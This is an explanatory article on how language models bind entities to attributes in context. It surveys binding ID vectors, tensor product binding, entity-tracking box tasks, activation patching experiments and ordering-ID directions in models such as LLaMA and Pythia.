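# How Language Models Bind Entities to Attributes and Variables to Values

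## What binding is and how researchers test for it inside a model

In research on language models, binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity, or which value belongs to which variable, in a text. A model needs binding whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The question is which city Bob lives in. To answer Bangkok, a model has to pair Bob with Thailand. Swapping the two countries keeps the same words in the passage but changes the right answer to Paris. A model that recorded only which words occurred would give the same answer for both passages, so it would get one of them wrong.

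Answering the question also requires knowing that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which the passage never mentions. The model learned that fact in training and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model reads. The weights cannot store the fact that Bob lives in Thailand, because the passage is new and Bob may live in Peru in the next one. Feng and Steinhardt therefore locate binding in the activations, the numbers that the network computes anew for each text.

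### The dispute before transformers

Classical computers typically bind a variable to a value by using the variable as an address that points to where the value is stored in memory, as Wu, Geiger and Millière describe in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). Neural networks have no such mechanism built in, and cognitive scientists in the 1980s disagreed about whether they could do without one, a central dispute in the field. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the neural networks of the time, known as connectionist models, lacked the structured representations that thought requires.

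One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples is the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Suppose a network represents it by switching on six features: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating, and Sally as patient. These features record who acts and who is acted upon. Yet the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same six, so they don't show whether Mary is loved or hated. A designer could add more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", but the network would then need roughly as many features as a language has sentences. The designer could instead let features combine according to a syntax, which in Fodor and Pylyshyn's view concedes the argument, since the classical theory already proposed combinable symbols. They accepted that a network could implement a classical machine but doubted that networks offered an alternative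 to one.

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) was a response to this attack. It divides a structure into roles (the slots) and fillers (what occupies them), and represents each as a vector (a list of numbers). Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every component of the filler's vector by every component of the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. To hold several bindings at once, the network adds the products.

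A tiny case shows why this works. Let the people be roles, with Alice = (1, 1) and Bob = (1, −1), and let the countries be fillers, with France = (2, 1) and Thailand = (1, 3). Then

$$
\text{France}\otimes\text{Alice} + \text{Thailand}\otimes\text{Bob} =
\begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 3 & -3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 4 & -2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

With the countries exchanged, the sum has rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two situations now have different matrices. Adding the four vectors would have given (5, 4) both times. To find Bob's country, we multiply each row by Bob's vector, component by component, add the products, and divide by 2, the squared length of Bob's vector. The top row gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the result is (1, 3), the vector for Thailand.

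Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is still possible as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, but the network must then unbind with specially computed vectors. If it uses the role vectors themselves, other fillers get mixed into the result. For example, if Bob's vector had been (1, 0), a query with Alice's vector would have returned France plus half of Thailand.

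The choice of roles matters as much as the multiplication. Smolensky considers a network that has to hold the pairs *ab* and *cd* together. If the only roles are "first in its pair" and "second in its pair", the sum is identical to the one for *ad* and *cb*, so the pairing is lost. To preserve it, an element's role has to specify its partner, as when *a* fills the role "has *b* to its right". Similarly, marking Alice as a resident and France as a residence doesn't record who lives where if Bob and Thailand carry the same two marks.

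Smolensky designed his scheme, but a language model learns its representations in training. Feng and Steinhardt's evidence suggests that the model binds an entity to its attribute more simply than with a tensor product, by adding a shared label (the binding ID vector) to the activations of both.

### The binding task and the box task

To study binding, researchers need texts in which the pairings are known and arbitrary. Feng and Steinhardt define a binding task by a set of entities and a set of attributes. A context pairs *n* entities with *n* attributes, and a query names one of the entities. The model succeeds if it gives high probability to the attribute paired with that entity. In their main version, the entities are first names and the attributes are countries, each a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). They sample 100 contexts and ask about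 every entity in each one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) widens the definition to entity groups, which are sets of two or more items that share a clause, and allows queries for any member of a group. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", researchers can ask what Ann loves or who loves pie.

Kim and Schuster (2023) introduce a more demanding test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The model reads a description of seven boxes, each containing at most three objects, followed by up to twelve operations that add objects, remove them, or move them between boxes. It then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and the answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The objects (book, rock, brain) are placed at random, so knowing where things usually are doesn't help. Tang, Zhao, Franco and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language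 Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that earlier research on mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models left out these state changes, which reduces the test to binding objects to boxes.

Kim and Schuster's best-known result is that code-trained models tracked the contents of boxes better than other models did. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained mainly on text, mostly repeated the opening description and ignored the operations. GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code, did better than a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned alongside the box. Even after seven operations had changed a box, it listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. The models also differed in whether OpenAI had tuned them on human feedback, so Kim and Schuster compared six of them. The three code-trained models, one of which had received no human feedback, all beat the other three.

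OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built these models, and the comparison could not rule out other differences. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore compared open models with versions of the same models that had been trained further on code. The extra code training clearly improved entity tracking in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B, but helped only slightly in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. They suggest, but do not test, that code training helps because writing correct code requires keeping track of each variable's current value.

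A newer result casts doubt on whether the box task measures the minimum a model needs to track entities. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories about someone tidying a room and compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. People choosing between two answers about similar stories were right 79.3% of the time. Pythia, a family of open models, reached human level at 410 million parameters, while the smallest model that had done well on the box task had 7 billion. The story test is easier in at least two ways, since guessing is right 50% of the time and the question is about where one object is, not everything a box contains. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that training on code may help models with the procedural format of the box task more than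 with tracking itself. They can't confirm this because Pythia's training data also included some code.

### The parts of a transformer that matter

Scores on these tasks show whether a model binds, but researchers have to examine its activations to find out how. This requires knowing only a few facts about the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

A transformer processes a text as a row of token positions, and at each position it keeps a vector known as the residual stream. The model's layers work one after another, and each adds something to this vector. Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the update at position *t* and layer ℓ as

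$$
\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.
$$

The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time, and Attn is what attention adds, discussed below. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, information that an early layer writes can remain many layers later. Different kinds of information can also occupy different directions in the same vector. Wu and colleagues compare the residual stream to a readable and writable memory, except that a transformer has to learn its own addresses.

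Attention is the only means by which information gets from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the output of one head at position *i* as a weighted sum over positions *j* up to and including *i*:

$$
\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_i W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).
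$$

Here **x** is the residual stream vector at a position and *d* is the size of the head. The matrix $W_{QK}$ scores each available position by comparing its key with a query from the current position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions that receive weight. Suppose a question about Alice has just ended, and a head scores the position of "France" at 4 and that of "Thailand" at 1. If these were the only two positions available, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05, and the head would copy mostly what the model had stored at "France".

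The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that information flows only from left to right. When a model reads "Alice lives in France", the vector at "Alice" can contain nothing about France, because France comes later, but the vector at "France" can contain something about Alice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a model therefore cannot answer who lives in France by using a copy of "France" at the position of "Alice". The information it does use has to reach the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

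### Interventions and causal models

The main experimental tool is the interchange intervention, also called patching. Researchers run a model on one input, replace some of its activations with the corresponding activations from a run on another input, and see how the output changes.

In Feng and Steinhardt's procedure, the experimenter runs the model on the passage about Alice and Bob and saves its activations, then does the same for a passage of identical form in which Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dave in the capital of Egypt. Next, the experimenter replaces the activations at "France" in all layers with those saved from "Japan". The activations at the later words of the first passage stay frozen at their original values, so the replacement cannot change what the model computes for Bob or Thailand. Finally, the model answers questions about Alice and Bob using the altered set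 of activations.

If the model still answers Paris for Alice, the replaced activations play no causal role in the answer. If its answers all match the other passage, that one position held all the information it used to answer. If it answers Tokyo for Alice and still answers Bangkok for Bob, the position supplies only Alice's country, even though the activations came from a passage where Japan was Carol's country. Feng and Steinhardt found this last pattern in LLaMA 30B.

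A single swap shows where information is stored. To test a claim about the procedure a model follows, researchers write the claim as a causal model, a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, and apply the same intervention to the algorithm and the network. One algorithm might store the number of the clause that mentions the queried person and return the country in that clause. Another might store the person's name and return the country that goes with it. Both always answer ordinary questions correctly, so researchers can't use those questions to tell them apart.

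A well-chosen pair of inputs can show whether a model's activations hold a clause number or a name. Suppose the original text says that Alice lives in France, Bob in Thailand and Carol in Peru, and the question is where Carol lives. The counterfactual text, which supplies the replacement activations, says that Dave lives in Egypt, Alice in Japan and Carol in Kenya, and the question is where Alice lives. The experimenter copies the last token's activations at one layer of the counterfactual run into the original run. If those activations hold the clause number, 2, the model should answer Thailand, and if they hold the name Alice, it should answer France. Peru would mean that the swap had no effect, and Japan would suggest that the model had already retrieved the answer by that layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues construct their inputs this way, so that each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

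Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. If 87 of 100 swaps produced the answer that the clause-number algorithm predicts, its accuracy would be 87%. How informative this figure is depends on the choice of inputs, because an algorithm can score well on pairs for which rival algorithms predict the same output. Researchers also use related measures. Wu and colleagues report how often a swap makes the new value the model's top prediction, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full set of probabilities that the network and the causal model assign to the next token.

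An older and less demanding method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Li, Nye and Andreas used one in 2021 on texts about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and it recovered the correct state of 75–76% of the entities. Kim and Schuster later reanalysed the beaker results and found that 87.6% of the cases were trivial, because the beaker either ended in its initial state or ended up empty, which a single instruction to drain it can reveal. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the rest.

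Even with better test cases, a perfect probe score shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may still produce its answers without using it. Fodor and Pylyshyn set a corresponding requirement for classical systems, that the structure of the symbols must cause the behaviour. To test for this causal role in a language model, researchers can change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the answer changes.

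## Binding ID vectors, the labels shared by an entity and its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a language model keeps track of who lives where by attaching matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to the words that belong together. In the passage about Alice and Bob, "Alice" and "France" would carry one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. They test the idea mainly on LLaMA 30B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and much of the later research on binding starts from these experiments.

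### The hypothesis

In Feng and Steinhardt's account, a model binds and retrieves in four steps:

1. It gives each pair an ID that doesn't depend on the words in the pair. The numbering starts at 0, so the first pair has ID 0 and the second has ID 1.
2. The activations at each entity store the entity together with its ID ("Bob", 1).
3. The activations at each attribute store the attribute together with its ID ("Thailand", 1).
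4. When a question names Bob, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches Bob's, and answers Bangkok.

Γ_E(*e*, *k*) denotes the activations that represent entity *e* with ID *k*, and Γ_A(*a*, *k*) denotes those that represent attribute *a* with ID *k*. The claim is strong because it implies that nothing else in these activations affects the answers. If an experimenter gave ID 0 to Thailand and ID 1 to France, the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

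A further hypothesis concerns the form of the labels. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model simply adds a vector for the ID to a vector for the word:

$$
\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).
$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the entity and the attribute themselves, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding ID vectors. An entity and its attribute share the number *k*, but their binding ID vectors can differ. The hypothesis requires only that the model can match $b_E(1)$ with $b_A(1)$ rather than $b_A(0)$.

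A transformer can use addition to bind because it keeps a separate vector at every token position, so the label at "France" isn't mixed with the label at "Thailand". Smolensky needed multiplication because his network added all its bindings together in one place. With addition alone, the vectors for two people and two countries would add up to the same total regardless of who lives where.

### Swapping one word's activations

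If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activations at one word should change only that word's part in the binding, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Across the passages they sampled, LLaMA 30B paired a substituted country with the person whose country it had replaced, and the other pair stayed the same. The hypothesis explains this because Japan, the first country in the passage about Carol and Dave, would carry ID 0, the same ID as Alice. If the model instead stored Carol's name at "Japan" and looked up countries by the person's name, it would find no country for Alice.

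They ran the same test on the names. If Carol's activations replace Alice's, for example, the model should answer Paris for Carol. The results again fitted the hypothesis. When they replaced both the name and the country in a pair, the model matched the new name with the new country. When they asked about the old name, which no longer had activations in the passage, the model showed a roughly even spread over the possible answers.

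The binding information wasn't quite as localised as the hypothesis suggests. Feng and Steinhardt found that both the name and the token after it encoded it, so they always replaced the two together. In a harder task, where the attributes were one-sentence biographies, swapping the names worked but swapping the attributes did not. They had expected this, because the swap replaced only the first token of each biography.

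### Moving activations to another position

These swaps leave open a simpler explanation. Japan and France appear at the same position in their respective passages, so the model might be matching words by position rather than by a label. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of the activations without changing their contents.

They could do so because LLaMA and Pythia use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. In this scheme, each attention head rotates its query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. For a query **q** at position *m* and a key **k** at position *n*, the score (leaving out the scaling factor) is

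$$
(R_m\mathbf{q})^{\top}(R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^{\top}R_{n-m}\mathbf{k},
$$

where $R_m$ is the rotation for position *m*. The score therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, RoPE divides each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own rate, by default from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

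Every layer applies these rotations when it computes attention, and none of them enters the residual stream. Replacing $R_n$ with the rotation for another position can therefore make later tokens treat the activations as if they were at that position. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names in opposite directions, one token at a time, until they had swapped positions. For example, if Alice started at position 20 and Bob at 30, the next step would put them at 21 and 29, and the last at 30 and 20. They then did the same with the two countries.

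The model still paired each person with the original country after the words had changed places, though the answers should have switched if position alone encoded the binding. Moving the names changed almost nothing, and moving the countries shifted the probabilities slightly and gradually.

This result rules out only one kind of position, the one a token appears to have when later tokens attend to it. The intervention changes that position but cannot alter anything that earlier layers have already written into the activations, such as a record that Thailand was the second country mentioned. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) note in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that such a record and a binding ID are interchangeable in lists that pair each entity with one attribute.

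Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that factorizability and position independence together imply their mechanism, at least for two pairs. Factorizability lets them define Γ_A(*a*, *k*) as the activations at *a* in any passage where *a* is the *k*-th attribute. Position independence lets them rearrange these activations in any order without changing which ones match. This argument concerns how the labels function and does not show whether the model adds them as vectors.

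### The preference for later countries

A country gradually became more probable as it moved to a later position, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a bias to correct for, and they give two reasons.

RoPE's inventors described it as weakening attention over long distances, which would favour countries closer to the question and could explain the bias that Feng and Steinhardt saw. Later research makes this explanation less secure. Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key receives the most attention at exactly that distance. They also showed that the decay appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector but disappears when they are random. In the trained model Gemma 7B, they found heads that use RoPE to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. *On the Emergence of Position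 Bias in Transformers* (2025) adds that even where RoPE does cause decay within a layer, the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones counteracts it over many layers by increasing the influence of early tokens. RoPE may still cause the bias, but Feng and Steinhardt did not show that it does.

Their other reason is that an experimenter can correct for the effect without knowing the right answers. One method is to give all the countries the same apparent position. Another is to subtract each country's typical log probability over all the questions, such as the median. Suppose a question about Alice gives log probabilities of −1.2 for the first country's capital and −1.0 for the second's, and a question about Bob gives −3.2 and −0.2. The second country scores higher both times. The medians are −2.2 for the first country and −0.6 for the second. Subtracting them leaves 1.0 and −0.4 for Alice,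 and −1.0 and 0.4 for Bob, so the correct country now scores higher for each person.

This second argument seems sound insofar as the bias is the same for every question, since such a bias cannot carry information about who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt use the correction in most of their later measurements and call the resulting measure median-calibrated accuracy. It compares only the attributes mentioned in the passage. A high score therefore shows that the choice of person moves the model's preference in the right direction, but not that the model would give the correct answer unaided.

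### Extracting the labels and switching them

No one can read a binding ID vector directly from the activations, because the model has already added it to the vector for the word. But if the additive formula holds, subtraction can isolate the difference between two labels. For the same attribute *a* under two IDs,

$$
\Delta_A(k) = \Gamma_A(a,k) - \Gamma_A(a,0) = b_A(k) - b_A(0),
$$

since $f_A(a)$ cancels. In practice, Feng and Steinhardt take the activations at the *k*-th country in one passage, subtract those at the first country in another, and average over 500 samples. The countries are random, so on average their own vectors cancel as well. The same procedure on the names gives $\Delta_E(k)$.

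They then use these differences to switch the labels, in what they call a mean intervention. They add $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at the first country and subtract it from those at the second:

$$
f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1),
$$

$$
f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) - \Delta_A(1) = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0).
$$

The vectors for the countries stay the same, but France now has Bob's label and Thailand has Alice's, so the model should swap the two answers. Switching the labels on the names instead should have the same effect. Switching both pairs of labels should restore the original answers, because the labels match again. The table gives LLaMA 30B's calibrated accuracy, measured against the original passage.

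| Vectors used | Question about | No change | Countries switched | Names switched | Both switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted differences | First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Extracted differences | Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Random directions, same length | First person | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random directions, same length | Second person | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

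The scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the intervention had merely damaged the binding, the scores would have been about 0.50, because there were two possible answers. The scores also recovered after both switches, which would be unlikely if each switch only did damage. Random vectors of the same length had essentially no effect, so the result must depend on the particular directions that Feng and Steinhardt extracted.

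Researchers have since obtained similar results in other models. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences of two pairs followed by a query. At the query, they subtracted the average vector for the queried pair and added the average vector for the other pair. The answer flipped every time, even though they had estimated the vectors on different entities. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, adapted the intervention to individual attention heads in four newer Gemma and Llama models. Changing the ID in these heads redirected attention to the corresponding object. They found the ID in both the queries and the keys of these heads in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

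### Distance between labels

A model could store its labels as a few unrelated vectors or use a continuous space in which many vectors could serve as labels. To find out which, Feng and Steinhardt made labels that the model had not produced and tested whether they worked.

They used LLaMA 13B, a smaller model, to save computation. Starting from a passage with two pairs, they subtracted $\Delta_E(1)$ and $\Delta_A(1)$ from the second pair, so that both pairs carried the same label. Accuracy fell to chance. They then added a new offset to each pair, choosing it from the combinations

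$$
h_E(\eta,\nu) = \eta\,\Delta_E(1) + \nu\,\Delta_E(2), \qquad h_A(\eta,\nu) = \eta\,\Delta_A(1) + \nu\,\Delta_A(2),
$$

with the same coefficients η and ν for the name and the country in a pair. The differences came from passages with three pairs. In this notation, the model's own three labels correspond to the coefficients (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feng and Steinhardt held the first pair's coefficients fixed and moved the second pair's over a grid.

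When the two labels were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they were far apart, the model answered reliably, even if the coefficients were negative or the new label fell outside the triangle formed by the model's own three. Most of these labels had never occurred in the passages from which Feng and Steinhardt took the vectors, so the model doesn't seem to look labels up in a fixed list. Its accuracy depends on whether the two labels are far enough apart to distinguish.

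Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the labels occupy a continuous binding subspace in which distance is meaningful. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) later used such a subspace to decode facts from activations. Feng and Steinhardt also speculate that certain attention heads compare the labels, since an attention score is a product of two vectors and could measure their similarity. Their experiment covered only a two-dimensional slice of the space and did not identify any such heads.

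### Other tasks and other models

The capitals task always puts a person and a country in the same sentence, so the labels might only record sentence structure. Feng and Steinhardt therefore tried a version they call Parallel, which lists both names before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"). They also wrote tasks about people's favourite foods, coloured shapes and people's occupations. In the occupations task, the model has to infer each person's job from a biography.

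To test whether the tasks share labels, the researchers took passages from the capitals task, each with three pairs, and erased the labels by subtracting the differences. They then added differences from another task. If each task had its own labels, accuracy should have stayed at about 0.33, the rate for guessing among three countries.

| Source of the added differences | Accuracy on the capitals task |
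|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Parallel | 0.87 |
| Foods | 0.80 |
| Shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Nothing added | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

The Parallel result shows that labels work even when a pair doesn't have its own sentence. Labels from the shapes task also did well, although that task mentions neither people nor countries. Those from the biographies were much weaker. Feng and Steinhardt had not expected the attribute vectors from that task to work, because its attributes are spread over many tokens. Based on the other results, they suggest that models may have one subspace dedicated to binding, whatever the topic. However, the table only covers transfer into the capitals task.

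A similar index may exist outside text. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models trained on images and text bind an object's features using visual space, and that this binding also doesn't depend on what the object is.

Feng and Steinhardt also compared models of different sizes in the LLaMA and Pythia families, both from 2023. They used three pairs and shifted every label by one place. If the names' labels shift, Alice receives the second pair's label, and the model should match her with the second person's country. If the countries' labels shift instead, the third country receives Alice's label, and the model should match her with that country. These predictions are more specific than those from a simple swap, and larger models followed them more closely. Every sufficiently large model in the two families showed the mechanism. The comparison left out the largest LLaMA model,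 with 65 billion parameters, because running it took too many resources.

They take the trend as evidence that models can become easier to interpret as they grow, contrary to a common intuition. Larger models do not necessarily hold more bindings, however. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) puts the capacity of Pythia models at between three and six bindings across sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

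Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that all of Feng and Steinhardt's tests used two or three pairs. They add that the questions always concerned the last item in a clause, which is true of the capitals task but not of the shapes task. In the shapes task, the passage has the form "The circle is blue" and the question asks which shape is blue.

### Three terms, and a further step of reasoning

Sentences often bind more than two things. Feng and Steinhardt wrote passages that combine a name, a country and a hobby, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." They held one of the three constant, named another in the question and asked for the third, which gives six arrangements. In all six, accuracy was 1.00 without an intervention, fell to 0.03 or less when they switched one set of labels, and returned to 0.99 or more when they switched both.

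These are the cleanest results in their research, perhaps because the model only has to copy the answer rather than work out a capital city. But since one term is the same in both sentences, the model can answer by matching the other two. The test therefore extends the mechanism to more kinds of pairs, but doesn't establish that a single label binds all three terms.

Another difficulty arises when one word belongs to two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and asked who did what with each item. "Food" goes with Alice for "prepares" and with Bob for "consumes", so a single label that identifies only the person is not enough. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger open models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had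 its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models tested, usually answered correctly on the combined sentences, though Bogdan and Lindsey could not determine how.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether a model can reason from bindings they had switched. In their one-hop task, the passage places Elizabeth in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan. To say which colour Elizabeth likes, the model has to connect Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. On this harder task, LLaMA 65B had an accuracy of 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Switching the labels on the countries reduced these figures to 0.25 and 0.28, and switching those on the names reduced them to 0.24 and 0.26. Switching both brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77.

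The figures after a single switch are further from zero than in the capitals task, but the model also made more mistakes before any intervention, when it was wrong 27% and 21% of the time. It therefore appears to have reasoned from the switched pairing about as well as from the original one. This suggests that the labels affect more than the final choice of a word to copy.

### Direct binding in multiple-choice prompts

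Binding IDs did not explain every task that Feng and Steinhardt tried. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that in a multiple-choice prompt, a model has to connect each option with its letter, an ability known as symbol binding. Feng and Steinhardt had a model classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put the two options before the review so that the model would have to bind each option to its letter before it could determine which one was correct. LLaMA 30B could not do the task in this unusual order, so they used Tulu 13B, a model further trained to follow instructions.

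Feng and Steinhardt compared a list that gave "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive" with one that gave "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". They copied activations from the second list into the first, starting at the end of each line and including progressively more of it. If the model used binding IDs, copying the activations at the option words should make no difference. "Negative" is the first option in both lists, so its activations would hold the same word and ID.

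Copying only the activations at the end of the option and the whitespace after it changed the answers almost completely. The tokens at those positions are identical in the two lists, so the difference must lie in what the model had stored there about the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The activations at the option hold both the option and its letter, and the model no longer needs the activations at the letter.

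It is unclear how far this exception extends. Both the task and the model differ from those in the main experiments, so the multiple-choice format, the instruction training, or both could be responsible. The order of the prompt may also matter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on multiple-choice prompts that put the question first, as is usual. Their evidence suggests that these models choose an option by the end of the list and connect it with its letter only just before answering. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options, a probe at the end of the list could still identify the position of the chosen option, but not its new letter.

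## What the binding subspace encodes

Feng and Steinhardt showed that a model can tell two binding ID vectors apart when they are far enough from each other, but they did not show what the vectors represent. Dai and colleagues found evidence that the model numbers the pairs in the order in which it reads them, rather than giving them arbitrary labels. They define an item's ordering ID as its place among items of its kind, counting from 0. In "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", the coffee and Box Z have ordering ID 0, and the stone and Box M have ordering ID 1. An item has an ordering ID even if the text never connects it with anything else, whereas a binding ID marks two items as belonging together.

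### A direction for first, second and third

Dai and colleagues used 1,000 texts that each describe seven objects in seven lettered boxes and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". From each text they took the activation at the box's letter in that last sentence, and stacked these activations as the rows of a matrix. They then applied principal component analysis without using the ordering IDs. This method finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on.

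In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the activations still lined up by ordering ID along the first component, regardless of the box's letter. In early and late layers, activations with different ordering IDs were mixed together. Partial least squares is a regression method that is given the ordering IDs, and its first direction predicted them about as well as the first component did.

To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers edited the activation **x** of the first box in the final sentence:

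$$
\mathbf{x}^{*} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha B^{\top}(B\mathbf{x} + \beta \mathbf{v}).
$$

The rows of *B* are the first two principal directions, **v** is one step along the ordering direction, β is the number of steps (up to six), and α scales the edit. For Llama2-7B, the step size is 2.5 and α is 3. Since the principal directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the edit multiplies an activation's existing coordinate *z* on the ordering direction by four and adds 7.5 for each step, giving 4*z* + 7.5β.

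The model then gave the contents of later boxes. Two of the published examples show this pattern, and in both the question is about the first box.

| Objects in the text, in order | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |

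In the first text, the model names the map twice and never names the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute this to each ordering ID occupying a range on the direction rather than a single point. Suppose the third object's range runs from 15 to 24 and the fourth's from 24 to 29. An activation that starts at 1 and moves in steps of 7.5 reaches 16 after two steps and 23.5 after three, so the model names the third object both times. The next step takes the activation to 31, past the fourth object's range, so the model skips the fourth object.

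Across all the texts, the paper measured the share of cases in which each object becomes the answer, which it calls logit flip. After three steps, the fourth object was the most common answer. Each object's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability, peaked at roughly the expected step and then fell, while the original object's logit kept falling. The same happened in five other sets of texts, about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things. Edits had a clear effect only in layers 7 to 15. Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B gave similar results.

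The peak score for the fifth object also rose in Float-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model, by about twice as much as in Llama2-7B. Dai and colleagues describe Float-7B as fine-tuned on code and suggest that code training makes a model more sensitive to the ordering direction. The comparison doesn't establish this, because Float-7B's developers trained it on arithmetic, and because Dai and colleagues used α = 5 for it, which makes each step 1.7 times as large as for Llama2-7B.

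Because the step size and scale are arbitrary, they also tried a version closer to Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions. They averaged the difference between activations with ordering ID *k* and those with ordering ID 0, kept only the part in the ordering subspace, and added it to the first box's activations. The answers shifted in the same way.

### Order is not token position

These results can be reconciled with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model kept each person paired with the original country after an intervention swapped the words' apparent positions. The intervention changed only apparent token position, such as "fourteenth token". If the model pairs items by order of mention, such as "second box mentioned", the pairs should stay the same.

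Dai and colleagues tested the distinction in three ways. In one, they put filler of varying length, such as "I will find out that", before the list. The coordinate on the ordering direction correlated strongly with ordering ID and hardly at all with filler length. This rules out absolute position, but not a box's distance from the start of the list, which still matches its order because the filler moves every box by the same amount.

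Dai and colleagues also controlled for token position by padding the texts with copies of a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z". The copies all name the same box, so that box counts as one item however many copies there are. By varying the number of copies, they could put the second distinct box in one text at the same token position as the third distinct box in another. The activations still lined up by ordering ID.

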